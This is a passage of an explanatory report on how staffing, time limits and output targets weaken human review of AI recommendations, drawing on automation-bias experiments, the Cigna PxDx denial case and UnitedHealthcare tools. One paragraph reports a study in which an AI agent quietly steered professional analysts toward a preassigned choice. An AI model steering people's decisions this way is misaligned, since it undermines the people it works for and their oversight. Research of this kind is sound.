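# Productivity pressure and short review times in AI-assisted decisions

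## How an AI recommendation becomes an organisation's decision

Many organisations let an AI system propose a decision and then require a person to approve it before it takes effect. Insurers process claims and hospitals read scans this way. The arrangement is usually called "human in the loop", and the person's job is to catch the system's mistakes. How many they catch depends partly on the software and partly on ordinary management: how many people the organisation employs to check, how long each has for a case, how much output their manager expects, and what consequences they face for disagreeing with the system. Failures can be serious. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mentions harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

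A recommendation is any output of the system that a person should check before the organisation uses it, whether a score, a label, a draft or a proposed action. The reviewer is the person who must accept, change or reject the recommendation.

### The path of one case

When a hospital bill arrives at a large American health insurer, software may compare it with the patient's policy, propose a denial with a confidence score and add the case to a queue. In *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, Knight writes that a large insurer's system may produce thousands of recommendations a day, and that reviewers concentrate on the complex ones, look over the rest for irregularities and approve them as a batch. The software stores a name and a timestamp. Knight wrote the article for a vendor and gives no data on how common this is, so it only illustrates the sequence.

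Once the reviewer accepts the denial and the letter goes out, the decision is the insurer's. The patient may appeal, but an appeal takes time and can undo some of the harm only for people who know they can appeal and have the energy to do it.

Management choices enter this path at four points.

Staffing is the first constraint on review because it determines the average time available per case, whatever the written procedure requires. If 3,000 recommendations arrive in a day and ten reviewers each have six hours for them, they can spend an average of 72 seconds on each case.

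The second choice is the time allowance. A manager may set a limit on review time (the working time a reviewer spends on one case) or let it depend on the length of the queue. Either way, the allowance should be compared with the time and effort needed to find out whether the recommendation is right. Spotting a duplicate bill may take seconds, while judging whether an operation was medically necessary may mean reading the whole record.

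An output target, a required number of cases per hour, day or month, can also put pressure on reviewers, even where staffing is generous. A reviewer who has fallen behind has a reason to accept the next recommendation without opening the file.

Finally, disagreeing with the system can be harder than agreeing with it. A reviewer may be able to accept a recommendation with one click but need a written explanation and a supervisor's signature to reject it. Some employers also set an agreement target, which specifies how closely reviewers' decisions must match the system's recommendations.

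### Overrides and catches

Reviewers override a recommendation when their decision departs from it. The override rate is the share of all recommendations that reviewers override, and software can log it automatically. The catch rate is the share of *wrong* recommendations that reviewers correct. Logs don't contain this figure because someone must first establish which recommendations were wrong.

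The override rate does not measure whether reviewers were right to override. If they override 50 recommendations out of 1,000, the rate is 5% whether all 50 overrides corrected real errors or all 50 rejected sound recommendations.

Experimenters often use a finer scheme. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes four outcomes for studies in which people answer, see the AI's advice and then answer again. People who start out right may reject bad advice or follow it, and only following it counts as over-reliance. People who start out wrong may accept good advice or reject it. Reviewers who see the recommendation as soon as they open a file give no first answer, so the scheme can't be applied to them. The catch rate is therefore the practical measure for most working queues.

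### Where the idea of automation bias comes from

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking it against other evidence. It produces two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, a person does the wrong thing because the system recommended it, as when a reviewer approves an unjustified denial. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no flag, as when a reviewer doesn't challenge a duplicate bill.

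The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. By the early 1990s, flight computers were monitoring engines and proposing actions as well as flying the aircraft, and the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka wanted to know how this affected flight crews. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulation in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist. The term was in use by the time of *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996). A later cockpit study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined it as the errors that follow when automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

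Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes an experiment from that programme in which 80 students ran a simplified flight task with 100 events to respond to. Some had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always accurate.

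Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Aided participants also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on their screen. Despite these mistakes, which people working without the aid rarely made, the aided group did better over all 100 events, with about 89 correct responses against 84.

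Skitka then tested remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no difference, nor did telling people that they *must* verify each instruction or displaying the word "Verify" beside it. Explaining the two types of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors. The students were doing a laboratory task for course credit, but the result should still concern an organisation whose main safeguard is a line in the procedure saying "reviewers must check".

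### Complacency, and trust that is reasonable

Complacency is closely related to automation bias, and writers do not always distinguish the two. Complacency usually refers to slack monitoring of a machine that the operator assumes is working, while automation bias refers to the final decision. Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into two forms. In the weak form, which is close to complacency, people never look at readily available evidence that contradicts the system. In the strong form, they have seen the evidence and follow the system anyway. The remedies would presumably differ, since more time may help a reviewer who has not looked at the evidence but will help less if the reviewer has seen it and deferred to the system.

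Following an accurate system is often sensible, for example when the software is right 97 times in 100 and a reviewer working alone would be right 90 times. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore count an error as automation bias only if the person could have found contrary evidence. They add that errors caused by an unreasonable workload can fall outside the term. A reviewer with 72 seconds for a file that takes ten minutes to read is not biased in any useful sense. Measuring the catch rate avoids this question, because the rate reflects every missed error, whatever the cause.

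People also make the opposite mistake of discounting advice from a system that performs better than they do, often after seeing it err once. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. In a review queue, it leads reviewers to override correct recommendations.

Some decisions can't be assessed with any of these measures. A catch rate, for example, makes sense only when someone can eventually say what the right answer was. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts an AI agent that was randomly assigned to lean towards one of two defensible choices. On the analytical decisions, the analysts followed the agent's lean 86% of the time. There was no error to catch, because either choice was defensible, but the agent had in practice settled most of the analysis.

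### The mammogram experiment

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known demonstration of this bias with an apparent AI system. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The system suggested a category for every image. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust it, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

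| Readers | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | about 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that each group corrected. Even the veterans corrected fewer than half. When the AI was right, the three groups performed almost identically, so a manager who looked only at those cases could not have told them apart. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the inexperienced readers' median confidence was nine out of ten in the AI's accuracy and two out of ten in their own skill.

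The column for right suggestions shows that readers moved away from a correct category about a fifth of the time. Across the 40 test images, the rates for right and wrong suggestions together imply that the inexperienced group got roughly 62% right and the very experienced group 71%. Accepting every suggestion without checking it would have scored 70%. This is a rough calculation, and a disagreement over one category may matter little to a patient, but it shows that wrong overrides can cancel out the benefit of catching wrong suggestions.

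The experiment shows that AI can sway expert readers, but its figures are not an estimate of what happens in a screening clinic. The AI was fake, its 30% error rate on the test images was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment also had no comparison with unaided reading, so it is unknown how many of the 12 images the same people would have got right alone.

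AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a July 2026 study in which ten readers saw cases first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product. The harm came from omission errors, in which readers missed cancers that the AI had also missed. Their median sensitivity on those cancers (the share they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On healthy images that the AI had wrongly flagged, the readers did better with it than without it.

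Experience may protect people more than the 2023 figures suggest. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of only nine readers, inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans with false AI alarms as unremarkable when they read them unaided, but only 23% once they saw the alarm. The very experienced readers' ratings did not change.

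Reviews of the field support the existence of automation bias, but its size is uncertain. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera in which faulty advice from clinical software raised the likelihood of a wrong judgement by 26%, a much smaller effect than the drop in the mammogram table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and concluded that explanations of the AI's output often fail to improve decisions, but that more effort spent on verification reduces complacency.

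In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of medical studies, Sánchez (2026) grades the evidence of benefit in screening as demonstrated and the evidence of harm as a "signal", because the latter comes from small or artificial experiments. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Sánchez also warns that researchers usually design trials to detect benefit, so the lack of strong evidence of harm does little to show that AI is safe.

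### Putting a number on the harm

Whether a review is worth having, and how good it needs to be, comes down to a short sum:

**Expected harm = cases × AI error rate × (1 − catch rate) × harm per uncaught error, plus the harm from wrong overrides**

The second part is the number of correct recommendations, times the share of them that reviewers override, times the harm each such override does.

Suppose an insurer handles 1,000 claims and the AI gives a wrong recommendation on 50 of them (5%). Reviewers catch 60% of these errors, and the 20 they miss cost $500 each, or $10,000. Reviewers also wrongly override 2% of the 950 correct recommendations, and these 19 mistakes cost $200 each, or $3,800. Errors therefore cost $13,800 in total, compared with $25,000 if nobody reviewed the recommendations. Review saves the insurer $11,200 before reviewers' wages are counted.

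The first row below shows that case. Each of the other rows changes one figure from it, and the harm of a wrong override stays at $200.

| AI error rate | Catch rate | Uncaught errors | Wrong overrides | Total harm | Harm with no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | $10,000 | $3,800 | $13,800 | $25,000 |
| 5% | 30% | $17,500 | $3,800 | $21,300 | $25,000 |
| 5% | 10% | $22,500 | $3,800 | $26,300 | $25,000 |
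| 1% | 60% | $2,000 | $3,960 | $5,960 | $5,000 |

At a catch rate of 10%, the review does more harm than good, even before counting the reviewers' pay. The same is true in the last row, where the reviewers are as good as in the first row but the AI has improved. The AI now makes so few errors that the reviewers' wrong overrides outweigh the errors they catch. To break even, the reviewers would need to catch 79% of the errors.

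The sum uses averages, which can mislead. If reviewers catch minor errors and miss serious ones, the true harm is higher than the formula gives, so it is better to calculate each type of error separately. The figure for harm per error should exclude harm that an appeal later repairs. The two parts of the sum are also linked, because a hurried reviewer who accepts every recommendation catches no errors but also makes no wrong overrides.

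Whoever runs the review mostly cannot change the AI's error rate or the harm each mistake causes. They can change the share of mistakes that reviewers catch, through staffing, time allowances, output targets and the burden of disagreeing with the AI. The question is how much difference each of these makes, and even for time limits, experiments have not all found the same effect.

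## Working out how long a review takes and how many reviewers it needs

Nobody can tell whether a time limit is too short without knowing how long a proper check takes. To find out, a manager has to list the steps of a review and time them, and only then work out how many reviewers are needed. If the procedure instead sets the time allowed by dividing the team's working hours by the day's cases, the limit reflects how much time the current staff have for each case, which may be less than a proper check takes.

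### Timing a careful review

The list of review tasks should cover everything a reviewer must open and compare to know whether the recommendation is right. For a proposed denial at a health insurer, that may mean the codes on the bill, the coverage policy, the doctor's notes and earlier test results. The list should also include any extra paperwork an override requires. If reviewers are given only enough time to accept a recommendation, every override puts them further behind.

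Whoever writes the list has to decide whether the reviewer is checking that two codes match or that a particular patient needed the treatment. An insurer that promises its customers a medical judgement has to allow reviewers time to read the file.

Experienced reviewers work through a sample of past cases, with no quota, while someone records how long each case takes. Logs from the live queue are a poor substitute because they show how long reviewers take at current staffing levels. A team that has been given three minutes per case will appear to need three minutes.

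The sample should include recommendations that the organisation already knows to be wrong, because whether reviewers catch them shows whether the timed reviews were careful. If reviewers average two minutes per case and miss most of the known errors, two minutes is only long enough to skim a case. Wrong recommendations also tend to take longer to handle, and a random sample of 100 cases with a 5% error rate would contain only about five, so it is worth adding more.

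The extra errors distort the average review time, so it needs correcting. Suppose sound recommendations take 5.5 minutes to review and wrong ones take 15.5. If a fifth of the recommendations in the sample are wrong, the average is 7.5 minutes. In the live queue, where 5% are wrong, it is 0.95 × 5.5 + 0.05 × 15.5, or 6 minutes. An organisation that skipped this correction would hire about a quarter more reviewers than it needed.

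The average is still not enough, because cases differ. The same six minutes might break down like this:

| What settles the case | Share of cases | Minutes per case | Share of total review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes and coverage policy | 70% | 3 | 35% |
| Doctor's notes as well | 20% | 8 | 27% |
| The full medical record | 10% | 23 | 38% |

A flat limit of six minutes would give most of these cases twice the time they need and the longest ones about a quarter of it. The average is the right figure for working out how many reviewers to hire, but it is a poor time limit for individual cases.

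### From minutes to reviewers

The conversion to staff is simple:

**Reviewers needed = cases per day × average minutes per case ÷ (60 × productive hours per reviewer × planned utilisation)**

Productive hours are the hours left in the working day after breaks, meetings and training. Utilisation is the share of those hours that incoming cases take up.

Reviewing 1,200 recommendations a day at 6 minutes each takes 7,200 minutes, or 120 hours. If each reviewer has 6 productive hours a day, the work needs 20 reviewers at full utilisation. At 85% utilisation, each reviewer contributes 5.1 hours and the work needs 24. If holidays and sickness leave each reviewer working 220 of the year's 260 weekdays, the organisation must employ 29 to have 24 present.

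If the budget pays for only ten reviewers at their desks, they have 60 hours between them, and the average review time falls to 3 minutes even with no slack. That is enough for most of the cases in the table, but the 360 harder cases alone need 78 hours. The ten reviewers couldn't finish those properly even if they accepted the other 840 without reading them.

The spread of review times also determines how many cases to time. In this example, the standard deviation is six minutes. An average from 100 random cases could easily be out by 1.2 minutes in either direction, which means needing anywhere from 19 to 29 reviewers at 85% utilisation. Timing 400 cases narrows the range to between 22 and 26. This takes about 40 hours of reviewers' time, a small effort compared with the consequences of getting the headcount wrong by five.

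### Why reviewers need slack

Cases arrive unevenly, and a team with no spare time can't recover from a busy hour. Planning for 85% utilisation provides that spare time, though it can look like paying people to sit idle.

Queueing theory gives the average number of cases waiting or under review as ρ/(1−ρ), where ρ (rho) is utilisation as a fraction. This formula assumes a single reviewer whose cases arrive at random and whose review times vary as much as those in the table.

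If L is the average number of cases in the system, a new case has L cases ahead of it on average, so it leaves after an average of L + 1 review times. L also equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time a case stays in the system. Since the arrival rate multiplied by one review time is ρ, L = ρ(L + 1), which rearranges to L = ρ/(1−ρ).

Multiplying that number by the six-minute review time gives the average wait before a review starts:

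| Utilisation | ρ/(1−ρ) | Average wait at 6 minutes per case |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 6 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 24 minutes |
| 85% | 5.7 | 34 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 54 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 1 hour 54 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | 9 hours 54 minutes |

Raising utilisation from 50% to 80% adds 18 minutes to the wait, while raising it from 95% to 99% adds eight hours. The wait rises so steeply because a backlog can shrink only in the reviewer's spare time, which is the fraction 1−ρ. Suppose ten unexpected cases add an hour of work. At 80% utilisation, the reviewer has 12 spare minutes in each hour and catches up in five hours. At 95%, the reviewer has only 3 spare minutes in each hour and takes 20 hours to catch up.

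The table overstates the problem for a team that shares one queue, because a case can go to whoever is free. If 24 reviewers share the 1,200 cases and arrivals are spread through the day, the standard formula for a shared queue gives an average wait of about half a minute. With 21 reviewers the average wait is between four and five minutes, and with 20 the backlog never levels off. A large team can therefore work closer to full capacity than a single specialist.

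For such a team, the stronger reason to keep some slack is that reviewers are sometimes absent. If two of 21 reviewers are ill, the other 19 have 114 hours to do 120 hours of work and finish the day 60 cases behind. A team of 24 can lose two people and still keep up. The 85% figure is somewhat arbitrary, and an organisation with loose deadlines could choose a higher one.

All these formulas assume that a review takes six minutes however long the queue is. Field studies of other kinds of work suggest that people change their pace as their workload changes. In *Impact of Workload on Service Time and Patient Safety* (2009), Diwas KC and Christian Terwiesch found in hospital records that when the load on staff who move patients around the hospital rose by 20%, each trip became 30 seconds shorter. In heart and chest surgery, a 10% rise in load shortened patients' stays by two days. But long periods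 of overwork slowed the service down again, and in surgery they were associated with a higher risk of death.

In *When Does the Devil Make Work?* (2014), Tom Tan and Serguei Netessine found that when restaurant waiters had light workloads, extra tables slowed service because the waiters put more effort into selling. Beyond a certain point, extra tables led them to sell less and work faster.

Neither study involved people checking recommendations, but both suggest that a manager shouldn't rely on the backlog as a warning. When reviewers can shorten reviews at will, an understaffed team may keep its backlog stable by spending less time on each review. A manager therefore needs to track review time as well as the backlog.

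### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Reviewers can spend almost no time on each case. In March 2023 ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had used a claims system to deny more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022. According to internal records, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 requests take about 100 hours, or 17 days for one person with six productive hours a day.

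The system is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments along with the diagnoses that justify them. Software compares each bill with the list and flags any that don't match. A medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna to review claims, then signs the denials. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed in batches without opening patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said 50 claims took ten seconds.

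The 1.2-second figure is an average from company documents, and Cigna disputes the account. But the number of claims alone leaves little time to read each one. One medical director reportedly denied about 60,000 claims in one month. A doctor who spent six hours a day for 21 days on nothing else would have had less than eight seconds per claim. The same director's total for January and February was 121,000, and two colleagues each signed more than 60,000 in two months.

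PxDx's designers left out the reading because it cost too much, not because the team had fallen behind. Former executives said an ordinary denial went through a nurse and a medical director and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without reading them. PxDx made it cheap to deny them. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, which would not have covered a conventional review.

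Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors. Even at two minutes each, reviewing 300,000 claims would take 10,000 hours. Under the staffing formula, that would require 47 doctors over 42 working days, assuming six productive hours a day and 85% utilisation.

#### Cigna's reply

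Cigna objected to almost every part of this description. It describes PxDx as a simple sorting tool for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, including chemical peels and vitamin D tests. It says the check happens after treatment, so it can't stop anyone from receiving care. According to Cigna, the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and the ones it turns down make up less than 1% of the company's total claims. Cigna says doctors can appeal or resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and those in its network shouldn't bill the patient for a denied test. It also says its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims and that the savings go to its clients.

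In a July statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software and "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* reports that, according to the company, mismatched claims go to a physician for individual review, at most 50 at a time.

Whether PxDx counts as AI makes little difference to the staffing question. Software proposed a denial and a doctor had to approve it, so the doctor needed enough time to tell whether the denial was right. That time depends on what "right" means. If the doctor's job was to confirm that two codes didn't match, the software had already done it, so a longer review would have added nothing and the doctor's signature was a formality. Cigna's defence is strongest on this reading.

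But the denial letters gave a medical reason. A doctor suspected that Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay because the test was not "medically necessary", and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read the records and found the test justified. The code comparison may well have worked as designed, but a reviewer could only find the mistake by reading the file.

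Nobody has published the share of PxDx denials that were wrong. It can't be worked out from appeals, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. A letter from Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers cited a figure of about 80% of denials overturned, which can't be applied to PxDx because it concerned requests for approval before treatment.

#### The lawsuit

Several Cigna members sued the company in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). On 31 March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a breach of the law, so the order is not a finding about what Cigna's doctors did.

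The health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that PxDx met this requirement because doctors used the system. Judge Dale Drozd disagreed, finding that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain wording of the plan, even under the standard most favourable to Cigna. He also considered a California law that allows only licensed health professionals to deny care as medically unnecessary. On the facts alleged, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

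Drozd dismissed every plaintiff's claim for unpaid benefits because none had identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Suzanne Kisting-Leung and two other plaintiffs could not pursue the claims about PxDx because they did not rebut Cigna's evidence that the system had not processed their bills. The three remaining plaintiffs kept their claim that Cigna had breached its duty to run the plans according to their terms, and two of them also kept a claim under California's unfair competition law. Drozd allowed the plaintiffs to amend the claims that failed.

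Cigna (2025) filed its answer that May. It again denied that PxDx is an algorithm and denied the allegation containing the 1.2-second figure. It admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers were sharing witness interviews with a second PxDx lawsuit in Connecticut. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that on 30 October Cigna members asked a California federal court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people. Given the subject and timing, this appears to be *Kisting-Leung*, where that request was due the day before. Under the schedule the parties proposed, they would file written arguments over the request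 until March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

### When saved minutes become a business case

Saving reviewers' time can be a good reason to buy software. If a tool finds the relevant page in a 200-page record, the reviewer can skip the search without losing anything. But a shorter review looks the same in a budget whether the tool has cut the time spent searching or the time spent thinking.

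Internal documents from UnitedHealthcare show how such savings are reported to the people who approve new tools. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, quotes minutes from a company committee that considered two tools in the spring of 2021. Both concerned prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay.

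Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization pointed doctors and nurses to the main evidence in a request. According to the minutes, the tool was never a valid basis for approving or denying a case. When committee members asked about the risk of bias, they heard that the clinician was responsible for verifying the evidence. They also heard that the tool had cut the average review by six to ten minutes in internal tests, and the committee approved it.

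If an organisation with 1,200 cases a day saves six minutes on each, it needs 24 fewer reviewers at 85% utilisation. If it saves ten minutes, it needs 40 fewer. Once the organisation has counted those salaries as savings in its budget, the saved minutes are no longer available for checking. The subcommittee's account of the meeting includes no figure for how often clinicians using the tool missed errors. The committee would have needed that figure to know how much of the time it could safely take back. An organisation can get it by repeating its timing study with the tool switched on, using the same mix of known errors.

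The HCE Auto Authorization Model, named after UnitedHealthcare's Healthcare Economics department, sorted requests into those the company could approve automatically and those that should go to its review staff. One factor in the sorting was how much money an automatic approval would save compared with paying a person to look at the request, so the length of a review helped determine whether a request got one.

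In early tests, this model sped up handling and increased denials. According to the minutes, the company explained the additional denials by saying that the original reviews had missed evidence against those requests. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations notes that clinicians who used the model denied requests more often, but that the document doesn't show the model making denials in their place. In May, members of the company's committee worried about the cost of rising manual review rates in the division that runs private Medicare plans for older Americans. They approved the model provisionally and agreed to revisit whether some automatic decisions should go to a person.

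The company's explanation is plausible. Hurried people miss things, and software that finds a disqualifying fact in a long record can make a review both faster and more accurate. But handling time and denial rate would be the same if the tool was good at finding reasons to refuse and reviewers had stopped looking for reasons to approve, so we can't tell from those figures alone which explanation is right.

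UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay, such as rehabilitation or a nursing facility, rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The subcommittee discusses this rise alongside the new tools, but the timing doesn't show that either tool caused it. The company was also moving this work to its sister company naviHealth, and its denial rate across all types of care was almost the same in 2022 as in 2019.

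Rereading a sample of the denials would be more informative. The inspector general of the US health department did this for requests that private Medicare insurers had denied in 2019, and found that 13% of them should have been approved. An insurer testing a new tool could do the same for denials made with and without it, using clinicians who don't know which are which. If the tool is finding evidence that people used to miss, the extra denials should be correct at least as often as the old ones. The insurer would also have to reread some approvals, since reviewers working faster can approve requests they should have denied.

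## What a time limit does to a reviewer's judgement

A reviewer who needs six minutes for a case and gets three has to leave something out. The harm depends on what they drop. Skipping a second look at two codes that plainly match does no harm, but a reviewer who skips the doctor's notes may have only the system's recommendation to go on. Psychologists have tested short time limits in several kinds of AI-assisted work. Participants usually became less accurate, but the results are mixed on whether they also relied more on the AI, meaning they followed its advice more closely.

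### How less time could lead to more reliance

Most obviously, a short limit makes people look at less evidence. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) measured this in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* by asking 45 people with no screening experience to find guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Each image appeared in full for a fifth of a second and then turned grey. To see any part of it again, people had to move a small window across it with the mouse, which let the researchers record how much of the bag they inspected.

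One group had ten seconds to search each bag and the other had five. The five-second group moved the window faster but still uncovered less of the bags that contained no weapon. Accuracy was 90.4% with ten seconds and 83.7% with five, mainly because the hurried group missed more weapons. For half the bags, people had an automated aid that indicated whether a weapon was present. With the aid, both groups stopped searching bags without a weapon sooner.

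People in a hurry also depended more on habit. In 70% of the bags with weapons, the weapon was in the same quarter of the image. The ten-second group found weapons equally well wherever they were, but the five-second group was 4.8 percentage points more accurate when the weapon was in that quarter. A claims reviewer short of time would presumably open the page where problems usually appear.

A short limit may also strengthen anchoring, the tendency for people's judgements to be pulled towards the first answer they see. On one account, people start from that answer and move away from it as they think of reasons to, so stopping early leaves them closer to it. In most review queues, the first answer is the system's recommendation. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people predicted students' performance with an AI's help. Those with less time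 moved less far from the anchor, while those who knew the subject moved further. However, the paper also mentions a study of shoppers judging prices in which time pressure made no significant difference to anchoring.

A reviewer who has seen little evidence, and whose view has hardly moved from the software's recommendation, will give that recommendation more weight in the final decision. This can be reasonable, because a time limit makes the reviewer's own judgement worse but doesn't change the software's output. A reviewer who knows they have rushed has good reason to trust the software more than usual. Greater reliance on the software therefore doesn't by itself show that a time limit did harm.

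### Three ways a decision can get worse

It's easy to confuse three different results in these experiments.

Overall accuracy can hold steady or even improve while reviewers catch fewer of the system's errors. A good system is right in the large majority of cases, so reviewers who follow it more closely also wrongly override it less often.

Another measure is how often people overturn a right judgement, dropping a correct first answer after they see wrong advice.

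Severity is how far the final answer is from the truth. Paying a $10,000 claim at $2,000 is a more severe mistake than paying it at $9,000, but each adds one to a count of mistakes.

Many studies measure how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that agreement doesn't show whether people relied on the AI appropriately, a weakness it shares with the override rate.

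### Twenty-eight pathology experts and a ten-second countdown

*Stuck on Suggestions* gives results for all three measures. Its participants were 25 pathologists (doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples), two trainees and one other member of pathology staff. More than half had over 15 years' experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because genetic tests work only on samples with enough tumour DNA. For direct DNA sequencing, the minimum is 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist wrongly puts a sample above that minimum, the test can miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

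Each person judged 20 images alone and then, two weeks later, judged the same 20 with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real model that was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.55 points | 15.29 points |
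| Average error with AI | 11.74 points | 12.23 points |
| Reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Right judgements overturned | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned judgements | 19.42 points | 27.79 points |

The AI improved accuracy overall. The countdown added about 1.7 points of error when people worked alone and 0.5 when they had the AI, so the AI also seems to have reduced the countdown's effect. But the difference between those two effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.46), so it may be chance. Even the 1.7-point increase was only just significant, on a one-sided test.

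The AI reduced the average error, but when people followed its advice across the 25% line, they ended up wrong more often than right. In 560 estimates, people with the AI moved a sample from the correct side of the line to the wrong side 38 times (about 7%), and from the wrong side to the correct side 29 times.

That 7% is a share of all AI-assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right. The share of *wrong* recommendations that misled someone must have been higher, so the result doesn't mean that people caught 93% of the AI's errors.

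The countdown did not detectably change how often people overturned a correct judgement, but with only 19 cases in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. By a rough calculation that assumes every estimate is independent, the true rate could have risen from 7% to about 11%.

The rise in severity is just as uncertain. The average error in the overturned judgements was 8.4 points higher with the countdown, but individual errors varied so widely that the margin of error is roughly 12 points either way. The researchers reported this difference without a significance test because they had so few cases. The experiment's firmest finding about time pressure is that reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017).

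### Weight of advice

Reliance in that table is based on a measure called weight of advice, which records how far a person moves from their own first estimate towards the advice:

**Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)**

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. Rearranging the formula predicts the person's final answer as their first estimate plus the weight times the gap between the advice and that estimate.

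Suppose a sample contains 20% tumour cells, and a pathologist estimates 20% but the AI's estimate is 40%. If the pathologist gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.48, the final estimate is 20 + 0.48 × 20, or 29.6%. At a weight of 0.54, it is 30.8%, which is 1.2 points further from the true value. Both estimates wrongly place the sample above the 25% threshold.

| AI's estimate | Final estimate at 0.48 | Final estimate at 0.54 |
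|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24.8% | 25.4% |
| 40% | 29.6% | 30.8% |
| 60% | 39.2% | 41.6% |

The extra reliance changes the decision only in the top row. When the AI's estimate is 40%, any weight above 0.25 crosses the decision threshold, so a pathologist who gives the advice a weight of 0.48 has already made the mistake. In this way, a time limit could leave the number of overturned judgements unchanged but make each one slightly worse.

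The effect should be small, however. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same experiment, gives the weights for the overturned judgements alone as 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it. The researchers suggest that this greater reliance made the errors more severe. But an increase of 0.07 moves the final estimate by only 7% of the gap between the person and the AI. If that gap is 40 points, the shift is 2.8 points, and it couldn't exceed 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Something else, quite possibly chance, must account for much of the 8.4-point difference.

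#### Problems with the measure

The basic formula fails when the AI agrees with the first estimate, because it then divides by zero. It can also give values below 0 or above 1. The pathology researchers therefore used a version that always falls between 0 and 1:

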